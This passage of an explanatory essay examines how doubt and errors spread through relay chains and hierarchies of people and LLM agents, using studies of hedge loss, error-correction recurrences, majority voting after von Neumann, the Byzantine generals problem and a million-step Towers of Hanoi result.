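When asked afterwards, the people relaying the forecasts remembered how reliable the forecasts were, and they rated reliability as at least as important as level. Paying them explicitly and equally for conveying both narrowed the gap, to losses of about 30% for level and 70% for reliability. A reminder on the recording screen to include both closed the gap completely. Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability does not come to mind while people are talking.

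Weak forecasts sounded more reliable after being relayed, but strong ones sounded less reliable by about as much, so the average level of doubt did not change. Listeners ended up treating good and bad evidence alike.

As a report moves up an organization, the changes can consistently make it sound more certain. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND study of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The study found that qualifiers disappeared when officials turned the report into an executive summary, and that people treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft went up the chain of command. The second finding is closer to an effect of depth than anything in the Challenger estimates, though here too the senior readers may have wanted a firm answer.

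### A hundred summaries in a row

A language model has the full text of the message it is passing on, so forgetting can't explain what it leaves out, as it can for people speaking from memory. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked 26 details of a 195-word news story about library renovations as it passed along 100 chains, each made up of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next one.

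On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived all 100 hand-overs. Most of the loss came early. Only about nine details were left after 20 hand-overs, and the chains lost little more over the remaining 80. A single retention rate describes this pattern badly, since a constant 98.9% per hand-over would give the same final total but leave about 21 details after 20 hand-overs. Some details were fragile and disappeared almost at once, while others, such as the name of the city, could have been passed on indefinitely.

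Hedges were among the details lost fastest. Half of those remaining disappeared at each hand-over, and quotations and percentages lasted only slightly longer. For the ministry, the greatest risk of losing caveats is therefore in the first summary. Removing a middle tier would save few of them, because most would already have disappeared at lower levels.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then took ten short texts with the same content, about artificial sweeteners, and varied how confidently they were worded. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hand-overs, all had converged on about 4.4, so the hedged texts had become more confident and the confident ones less so, much like the forecasts in the voice messages. People who read the relayed texts from these and similar chains found them more credible than the originals and recalled fewer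 facts from them.

All the chains used the same model and the same instruction, "Share the important parts," which encourages agents to drop hedges. The on-screen reminder in the voice-message experiment suggests that asking agents to keep hedges might have helped a good deal.

### What a lost 70% costs

Doubt can disappear from a report through small changes at each level. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 70% chance that a bridge is sound. She writes "probably sound, but I could not get under the deck". Her engineer shortens this to "appears sound", and the director, who has 25 bridges to cover, writes "sound".

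The head of department can order a survey from a platform under the deck for £20,000, which will settle the matter. Repairing a fault that the survey finds costs £200,000. A fault that nobody finds will cost £1 million in the end. If the chance of a fault is f, the expected cost in pounds is

- without a survey: 1,000,000 × f
- with a survey: 20,000 + 200,000 × f

so the survey is worth ordering whenever f is above 2.5%. At the inspector's 30% it costs £80,000 on average, against £300,000 for doing nothing. But the head of department has only the word "sound", which she takes to mean a 0.5% chance of a fault. On that reading doing nothing costs £5,000 and a survey £21,000, so she does nothing. The mistake costs £220,000 on average.

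She might know that her directors strip out doubt, and allow for it. Suppose the department lists 20 bridges as "sound", of which 18 have a 0.5% chance of a fault and two are guesses like this one, with a 70% chance of being right. If she knows these proportions but not which bridges are the guesses, then as far as she can tell each of the 20 has a 3.45% chance of a fault, which is above the threshold.

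| What the head of department does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Believes the reports and surveys nothing | £690,000 |
| Distrusts the reports equally and surveys all 20 | £538,000 |
| Has the inspectors' estimates and surveys the two doubtful bridges | £250,000 |

General suspicion recovers £152,000. The other £288,000 cannot be recovered because the reports no longer distinguish one bridge from another. The same would be true if all 20 bridges had been reported as "probably sound", which is closer to what the AI chains ended up reporting. That wording is more modest, but it still would not help anyone choose where to send the platform.

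*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* makes a similar point about AI agents that have to act together. Two agents may recommend the same action for different reasons, and if they exchange only recommendations, neither learns how sure the other is. The paper proves that, in a simple setting, agents can achieve strictly more by exchanging unbiased probabilities than by exchanging proposed actions. It also reports the same advantage when language models solved mazes together.

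### Carrying doubt across a hand-over

A developer could try to measure the root's uncertainty rather than rely on its wording. Several standard methods estimate a language model's confidence in its own output, and a developer could apply one to the final answer. *Lost in Communication* (Emde et al., 2026) tested whether this picks up doubt that began further down. A sub-agent answered a question, an orchestrator relayed the answer, and the researchers applied four of these methods to both agents' answers. They used three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The tasks covered factual knowledge, estimates of magnitude and tool use.

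The two sets of readings correlated only weakly, even when the content of the relayed answer was fixed. An orchestrator that receives the sentence "the bridge is sound" can repeat it with high confidence because repeating a sentence is easy. Emde and colleagues call this effect vanishing uncertainty. Their experiment covered these readings, not the hedges in the text, so an orchestrator might preserve the word "probably" while the estimator registers nothing unusual. The result rules out relying on a confidence reading at the root to detect guesses made at the leaves.

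The delegate therefore has to include its doubt in what it sends. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system in which one agent interviewed a person, another extracted the content into a fixed structure, and a third answered questions from it. Because the structure did not properly separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, the last agent presented all of them with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents attach a signal drawn from their internal state to each hand-over, arguing that neither a score nor a verbal explanation is enough. Such a signal might work in a hierarchy of similar models, but a human principal could not read it.

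A bare number is limited too, because it may not preserve the context that the next agent needs to decide what to verify (*LProp*, 2026). From "70%", the head of department would know to order a survey, but she would need "could not get under the deck" to know which kind. An experiment in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) supports sending the grounds as well. Its sub-agents sent up their current state, a request and the evidence from their tools, and the researchers removed one of these at a time on a test of general-purpose agents. Every removal lowered the success rate. Removing the evidence lowered it most, because without it the orchestrator could not judge whether the sub-agent's report was reliable.

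## Whether the next agent repeats, magnifies or corrects an error

A member who receives evidence along with a report may be able to correct errors in it, a possibility the p^k calculation leaves out. If later members correct even some of the errors that reach them, the share of wrong results can level off as the hierarchy gets deeper.

### How repair limits error

Let p(k) now stand for the probability that a result is wrong after k hand-overs. (In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that a hand-over was right.) At the next hand-over, a right result turns wrong with probability e, the link error rate. The member who receives a wrong result repairs it with probability c, the correction rate. So

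p(k+1) = p(k)(1 − c) + (1 − p(k))e.

The share of wrong results, p, stops changing when repairs balance new errors, or p × c = (1 − p) × e. Solving for p gives a limit of e/(e + c). Each hand-over multiplies the remaining distance to that limit by 1 − e − c, so a higher correction rate both lowers the limit and means p approaches it faster. The figures below assume a link error rate of 5% and a result that starts out right.

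| Correction rate | Wrong after 3 hand-overs | Wrong after 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 26.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 11.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Repair makes a modest difference in the bridge ministry, with its three hand-overs, and a very large one in a chain of ten.

A careless reviewer can also make good work worse, since e includes the cases where someone "corrects" a result that was right. Suppose a director corrects half of the wrong ratings she receives and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. If 20% of the ratings are wrong before her review, 14% are wrong after it. But if only 3% are wrong before, 6.35% are wrong after. Her review reduces errors only when more than 9.1% of the ratings she receives are wrong.

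AI agents both pass on errors and correct them. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish these two cases from a third, in which an agent overrides a right answer. They trained a predictor on records of finished runs. For each exchange, it estimates one effect on the receiver's risk of error if the sender was right and another if the sender was wrong. The second effect can lower the estimated risk, so the predictor can account for an agent correcting an error. It was about five percentage points more likely than a baseline, on average, to rank a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the rates at which they corrected or spoiled each other's work may be a poor guide to larger models.

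### When errors grow instead

The limit in the table applies when every error has the same chance of repair. Suppose instead that half of all new errors are obvious and the next member always fixes them, while the other half are invisible and never fixed. The average correction rate for a new error is still 0.5, but 24% of results are wrong after ten hand-overs, compared with 9.1% when every error has the same chance of repair. The share keeps rising towards 100% because the invisible errors accumulate. A developer who measures the correction rate on easy mistakes will therefore underestimate how often a deep hierarchy produces wrong results.

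Errors can also get bigger, which the recurrence cannot show because it counts each result as simply right or wrong. A misread steel price in one district's notes becomes a much larger mistake if the director uses it to cost repairs in the other four districts. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, write down a version for the size of an error:

h(k+1) = a × h(k) + b,

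where a is the proportion of the old error that carries over and b is the new error added at each step. If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). If a is above 1, it grows. At a = 1.2, an error is six times its original size after ten hand-overs, even if nobody adds a new one.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy that sorts failures in real systems into 14 kinds in three broad groups: faults in the specification of the system or task, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Misalignment, as when one agent ignores what another has told it, adds to e. Skipped or incorrect checks reduce c. A faulty specification is harder to assign to either term, because the work is wrong before the first hand-over. This initial error has no lasting effect in the recurrence, where the limit is the same wherever p begins, but in practice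 it may never fade, because agents who check a report against a mistaken brief will find that the two agree.

### Predicting a system from its parts

If errors shrink at some agents and grow at others, one average rate is not enough to identify the agents that make them worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured each agent's response to errors separately, then tested whether those measurements predicted what happened to the final answer. Their model is called REPA.

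The measurements come from pairs of runs that use the same question, model and workflow, one normal and one with an injected error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucination (invented content), faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. Yu and colleagues use many such pairs to fit two sets of numbers for each agent. One describes how the injected error and other agents' messages change what the agent reads, and the other describes how a change in what it reads affects what it writes.

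REPA then traces every route from the injected error to the final answer, multiplies the responses along each route, and adds the products. Suppose a single score measures each change, and the first agent's output changes by half as much as its input, and the second agent's by 0.8 times as much. An error that enters at the first agent reaches the end at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of its original size. If the same false statement also goes straight to the second agent, that route adds 0.8, for a total of 1.2. The product resembles p^k, except that each agent has its own factor and the layout of the system determines which factors multiply.

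To test the predictions, Yu and colleagues ranked conditions by how strongly the final output responded to the injected error. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.47 for direct regression, which relates the injected error to the final output and ignores the agents in between. REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26 for regression. Developers could therefore use it to find the more fragile of two designs, but not to estimate the probability of failure. Some of the changes it counts may even be improvements, because the answer in the normal run may have been wrong.

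REPA can also help find the agent where a fault began. In one test, the researchers disabled an agent and tried to identify it from the changes in the run. REPA, which discounts the deterioration each agent inherited from others, found the disabled agent 77% of the time, while comparing local changes alone found it 43% of the time. In a related experiment, the researchers could restore only one agent's instructions. Using REPA to choose that agent raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, almost matching the intact systems' 32%. The faults were artificial and the systems were small, but the results suggest that the agent with the most visibly bad output is often the wrong one to repair.

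### One false input or many

Yu and colleagues also counted how many answers the injected errors spoiled. They tested six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy, on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. All the agents in a run used the same model, either Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

When a factual error went into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the true text to correct the error with, which no agent had when the error was in the shared input.

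A stronger model did not prevent this. The largest of the three was the most accurate in every workflow before the injection, but still lost between 21 and 33 points when all its agents saw the error. The arrangement of the agents also mattered. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, injecting a false statement cut the accuracy of a mesh of agents that read one another's messages from 38% to 8%, but cut that of a workflow with rounds of feedback only from 34% to 28%.

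### Three agents in a row

The experiments in *Hallucination Cascade* let errors arise naturally. In each of 500 runs, Jamshidi and colleagues had two or three agents take turns answering the same question, on a subject such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and everything earlier agents had written. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported by the evidence) to 1 (poorly supported).

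In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. In the two-agent chains it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, however, worsened slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what happened to them.

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims followed |
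|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still wrong | 21.3% |
| Less wrong than before | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| More wrong than before | 7.3% |
| Right or needed, but spoiled or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into something else | 1.6% |

Correction was about five times as common as magnification. The deletions help explain how hallucination and accuracy could both fall, because removing a doubtful claim reduces hallucination without adding a true fact. Anyone who needs a complete answer may not want this kind of improvement. The three-agent chain was less accurate than a single agent, which scored 0.792.

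The hallucination score may have fallen because later agents repair errors, or only because LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct writes fewer unsupported claims than the other two models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. For instance, the average for all of LLaMA's answers is identical to the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains.

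Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate real repair from the effect of which model goes last. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better), so the choice of last model clearly mattered. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it went first, so it did better when it had two earlier answers to work from. Some of the repair was therefore probably real, though less than the headline figure suggests.

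Each agent could also return to the original question, which many members of a hierarchy cannot do. The experiment added one more agent to a sequence of revisions but did not add any tiers. The researchers also planned chains of five and seven agents, but the published results stop at three, which is too few to show whether the score levels off or starts to rise again.

### Does a supervisor stop errors?

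In a hierarchy, the member who combines the reports can compare them and correct errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested arrangements with and without such a member. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same tools and total token budget. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5.

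| Arrangement | Error amplification in the record of the run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Several agents, answers joined without comparison | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Several agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| An orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| An orchestrator with workers who also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the record of each run, to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. They estimated that independent agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Failing 17 times as many would be impossible, because the single agent already failed more than half the time. In their regression, once they controlled for the other measures of coordination, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance.

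The difference between the arrangements still fits the recurrence. Nobody compared the independent agents' answers, so the correction rate was zero by design, and factual errors rose by 4.6% relative to a single agent. Where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. An orchestrator was especially good at catching omissions, meaning failures to mention something already established. The omission rate was 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

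Fewer factual errors did not always mean more finished tasks, because coordination used tokens that the agents needed for the work itself. With an orchestrator, performance rose by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could research separate topics, but fell by 50% on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before.

The results of two other experiments on hierarchies seem to contradict each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*,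 damaged or blocked messages between agents running on newer models. Their flat system completed 53.0% of its tasks, the chain 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%.

The two papers use "hierarchical" to describe different things. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent saw several attempts at the same sub-task, so it could compare a faulty answer with a sound one. A flat group could also use this redundancy. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, a supervisor had one worker and depended entirely on that worker's report. Their flat system kept the chain and added a second route, which carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent that made the decision.

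The size of the gap Zhou and colleagues found also depends on which messages they damaged. In the main experiment, five of the six faults damaged the evidence on its way up from the worker, which the flat system also sent by a second route. When the fault damaged an earlier message, the three arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second route to the evidence, but it shows little about hierarchies as such.

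A second look at the source worked as well as a second route. In 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy on website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues blocked an observation that the worker needed. The worker later obtained another view of the data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another view failed. On a matched set of damaged runs, switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching to better models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

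Repair also requires someone to notice that something is wrong. When the evidence failed to arrive at all, the failure always produced an immediate signal. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no such signal, because the message still looked complete. These are close to the invisible errors that defeat an average correction rate. (Some of the failed runs had the right answer, since Zhou and colleagues also required the expected evidence behind it on certain tasks.)

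All three groups of researchers compared small systems with at most a few levels. Their results are relevant to how a hierarchy should connect its members, but they do not show what happens as it gains more levels.

### Long sequences without review

Studies of one model working repeatedly include much longer runs. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. In this study, a user delegates one editing job after another to a model. Because there is only one level of delegation, the experiment concerns the length of a sequence, not the depth of a hierarchy.

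Each edit has an inverse. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. Perfect work would restore the original, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. Each edit ran in a fresh session that received the current version of the document but not the original. The session therefore had almost no way to repair earlier damage, so the correction rate was close to zero.

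After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. If every round trip had lost the same share of the content as the first, it would have scored 56%. In a longer test of 50 round trips it scored 58.7%, whereas a constant rate would have left 5%. Losses continued, but they slowed down, as they did in the chains of a hundred summaries.

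Damage in individual runs was less even than the smooth averages suggest. Most round trips did little damage, but some lowered the score by 10 points or more. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one within 20 edits. Review should therefore help, because a check that caught only the worst failures would prevent most of the damage. But the strongest models mainly altered content, while weaker ones mainly deleted it, and it is much harder to spot a few wrong amounts in a ledger than to notice that half its entries are missing.

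Giving the models tools for running code and handling files did not help. GPT 5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools, slightly lower than without them. Python was an exception among the 52 fields, since 17 of the 19 models kept the code essentially intact.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later qualified these findings. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test in which nobody checks the work between steps, and say that their tools were simpler than those in commercial products. They add that verification and specialised software can reduce the damage, and that the scores do not measure whether users got what they wanted. They put the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 edits, and at under 1% on average for Python. The models date from March 2026 or earlier. GPT 4o, from 16 months before GPT 5.4, had scored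 only 14.7%, so newer models may well do better. The losses still occurred because each session worked from a damaged copy with no original to compare it with.

A model that keeps its whole history in view can make new mistakes because it sees its old ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many turns, then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The larger that share, the more likely a model was to make another mistake. Using a larger model did not fix this, but models that reasoned step by step before answering largely avoided it.

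In the recurrence, e rises with the number of errors already made, so each error makes another more likely. This result too concerns the length of one agent's work. It gives a reason to delegate, because a sub-agent that starts with a fresh context does not see its parent's record of mistakes. But if the parent puts a wrong total into the brief and leaves out the numbers behind it, the sub-agent cannot find the error.

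## Redundancy: building a reliable whole from unreliable parts

Redundancy means doing the same task several times and comparing the results. If three agents each add up the same numbers, a mistaken total will probably differ from the other two, and the parent agent can throw it out. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that redundancy can keep a computation of any depth reliable, provided that the parts are not too noisy.

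### Three answers and a vote

Suppose three inspectors separately rate the same bridge as sound or unsound, and their engineer accepts whichever rating at least two of them give. Each inspector is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability e³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e), because there are three ways to choose the pair. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

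3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

At e = 5% this comes to 0.725%, so tripling the inspectors cuts the error rate by a factor of seven. The gain is larger when the inspectors are more accurate. At 1% the vote cuts errors by a factor of 34, but at 20% it only about halves them, to 10.4%. At 50% it has no effect, and inspectors who are wrong 60% of the time produce a majority that is wrong 65% of the time. All these figures assume that the inspectors err independently, which is not true if they fill in the same faulty form.

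A hierarchy can lose some of this gain. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of counting the same nine votes. A supervisor can count them directly, or three leads can each collect three votes and report only the majority verdict. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the direct count is wrong 2.0% of the time and the count through leads 3.0%. It takes five wrong votes to make the direct count wrong, but four can make the count through leads wrong if two fall in each of two groups. The difference disappears if each lead reports the number of votes on each side, which takes two bits instead of one.

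### A voter that makes mistakes

Von Neumann (1952), in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens when the voter is as fallible as any other part. His "majority organ" is a component with three inputs that normally outputs the value most of them carry, but outputs the opposite with probability v.

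Let x be the error rate of each input, and let M = 3x² − 2x³ be the chance that most of the inputs are wrong. The output is wrong if the majority is right and the voter reverses it, or if the majority is wrong and the voter reports it faithfully:

new x = v(1 − M) + (1 − v)M = v + (1 − 2v)(3x² − 2x³).

If many rounds of voting follow one another, the output of each round becomes the input of the next. An error rate that starts at 20%, with voters that err 5% of the time, falls to 14.4%, 10.0%, 7.5% and 6.5% in four rounds. To find where it settles, set the new x equal to the old one. One solution is always x = ½. The others are

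x = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6v)/(1 − 2v))),

and they exist only if v is below 1/6. The smaller one is where the error rate settles if it starts below one half. If it starts above one half, it settles at the larger one, because the votes then reinforce the wrong value.

| Voter's error rate | Error rate after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

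Below the threshold, a signal can pass through any number of rounds and stay mostly right. At or above it, the error rate drifts to 50% whatever its starting value, and the output becomes unrelated to the input. Voting has this threshold because its ability to correct errors depends on how many inputs are still right. With a fixed correction rate, there is no threshold, and the limit e/(e + c) rises smoothly as e grows.

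A useful machine must compute as well as vote, and computing makes errors harder to control. When a component combines three inputs that carry different information, an error in any of them can make the output wrong. The output's error rate can therefore be as high as v + 3x, where v is the component's own error rate and x is the error rate of each input. Von Neumann therefore ran three copies of each part of the circuit and voted on their outputs before the next computing step. His proof that this works requires v to be below 0.73%, and at that limit the final error rate is 6%. He noted that more voting at each step would raise the 0.73% limit, but that no method would work if the majority organ's error rate were 1/6 or more.

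The condition does not depend on the circuit's depth, so a circuit that satisfies it has the same error bound with ten layers as with ten thousand.

The output of such a circuit still comes from one last component, so it cannot be more reliable than that component. Similarly, the head of a ministry department may copy a rating wrongly into the report, however many times her staff have checked it.

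### How far a signal survives

To see why a long computation needs several routes for its signals, consider one signal that passes through a row of noisy components, each of which reverses it with probability v. Each component multiplies the signal's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2v. With v = 1%, the signal is right only 57% of the time after 100 components. (The p^k formula gives 37%, because it counts only the runs with no reversal at all, whereas a second reversal can undo the first.)

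Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, turned this decay into a limit on every circuit of noisy components, whatever its design. They measured the surviving signal as information, meaning how much the output reveals about an input. A noisy component passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2v)² of the information that reaches it. But if each component has k inputs, a circuit with d layers has up to k^d routes to its output. The information that the output can hold about all the inputs together is then at most

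(k(1 − 2v)²)^d bits,

as long as k(1 − 2v)² is greater than 1. If it is not, the total never exceeds one bit, which is too little for any task that depends on many inputs. Reliable computation therefore requires

v < ½ − 1/(2√k).

The noise limit is 21.1% for components with three inputs and 14.6% for those with two. For one input it is zero, so any noise will eventually destroy a signal in a plain chain. Staying below the limit is necessary but does not guarantee success, since majority voting on three inputs already fails at 16.7%. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majorities of any size. Larger votes tolerate more noise, with a threshold of 23.3% for five inputs.

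Noise also increases the depth a circuit needs. By the same bound, a circuit of three-input components that computes a function of very many inputs must be at least 24% deeper if v is 5%, and nearly three times as deep if v is 15%. So extra layers can help correct errors if they compare copies.

### What the copies cost

Von Neumann's first construction triples the number of components with every extra layer. For a calculation 160 layers deep, the number grows by a factor of 3^160, or about 2 × 10^76, and he dismissed the method as impractical.

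His second method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that carry the same message. The message is "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing step, an extra stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which reduces the share of wrong wires. Because the whole bundle carries the message, its reliability isn't limited by a single final component. The method works if each component's error rate is below 1.07%, and the redundancy it needs per component barely depends on depth.

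Making the whole reliable still takes thousands of copies of each component. For components that err 0.5% of the time, von Neumann put the chance of a malfunction at 2.7% with 1,000 wires per bundle and at about 1.6 in ten billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors would need bundles of 14,000 wires. Once bundles are that large, a small increase in size adds a lot of reliability. Enlarging them by a quarter, to 17,500, would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

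The bridge ministry has only three hand-overs and could manage with three copies. Suppose that the only ratings are "sound" and "unsound", and that inspectors, engineers and directors each get a rating wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that everyone takes a vote of the reports they receive before passing on a verdict, and that the head of department makes no mistakes of her own.

| Arrangement | Members | Ratings that are wrong at the top |
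|---|---|---|
| One member for each job | 156 | 13.6% |
| Three for each job, all reading the same reports | 466 | 2.1% |
| Three for each job, each with separate staff | 3,616 | 1.0% |

The second arrangement removes most of the errors but needs three times the staff, and two mistaken inspectors will still mislead all three engineers. The third arrangement avoids this by giving each engineer different inspectors and each director different engineers, so the number of inspectors grows by a factor of 27. It has the same structure as von Neumann's tripling circuit, with people as the components. In both arrangements, every manager has to read 15 reports instead of five.

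### Silence, wrong answers and contradictory ones

The number of copies a system needs depends on how its members fail. Computer scientists usually distinguish members that stop working, members that give a wrong answer, and members that give different answers to different recipients.

If members fail only by stopping, f + 1 of them are enough to survive f failures, because any member that still answers is correct. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) builds its theory on failures of this kind, where an answer is either correct or missing. It excludes general debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

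If members can answer wrongly, the right answers have to outnumber the wrong ones. Tolerating f wrong answers therefore takes 2f + 1 members and a reliable principal to count the votes. For example, tolerating one wrong answer takes three members, because two members would tie.

Contradictory answers matter when members must act together and no reliable principal can count votes for them all. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) analyses this case using the example of generals around a city who must agree on whether to attack, although some may be traitors. It proves that if messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f such faults, so it needs at least four to withstand one.

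For example, a bridge joins a northern and a southern district, and a director tells each district's engineer whether to close it. The engineers must both do the same thing, since closing only one end would trap traffic on the bridge. If the director is not faulty, they must also follow her order. The engineers can tell each other what order they received, but one of the three people may be faulty.

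Suppose the northern engineer hears "close" from the director, but the southern engineer reports having heard "keep open". If the southern engineer is lying, the director is reliable and the northern engineer must close his end of the bridge. But the director may instead have given them different orders. The northern engineer cannot tell which happened, so he has to close his end in both cases. If the director did give different orders, the southern engineer faces the same problem. He heard "keep open" from the director and has to obey for the same reason, so the bridge closes at one end only.

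Adding a third engineer solves the problem. Each engineer tells the other two what the director said, then follows the majority of the three orders. If the director gave conflicting orders, all three engineers are reliable and compare the same set of orders, so they reach the same decision. If one engineer lies, each of the others still has two true orders and one false one. Signed orders would solve the problem with only the original three people, because neither engineer could forge an order, and two conflicting signed orders would expose the director.

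This can happen without malice, because an orchestrator that writes a separate brief for each sub-agent can contradict itself by accident. If the sub-agents only report back, and the orchestrator's judgement is sound, 2f + 1 copies are enough. If they act on their briefs, a shared document removes the danger by giving them all the same instructions, and it takes fewer resources than adding agents.

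### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that fits the p^k calculation almost perfectly. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier experiment, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

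The system, called MAKER, gave each agent a single move. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the position that would result. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The next agent received that move and position but no earlier history. The task therefore required more than a million hand-overs, and any uncorrected error would ruin the result.

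Several agents attempted each move, and the system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. To see how well this works, suppose an agent is right with probability p and that there is only one possible wrong answer. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The mirror image has k more wrong votes than right ones, where the original has k more right than wrong, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

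1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

About one in a thousand of the agents' short answers was wrong. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the following results for the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Chance that a move is wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

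Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes. At this error rate, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only about one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

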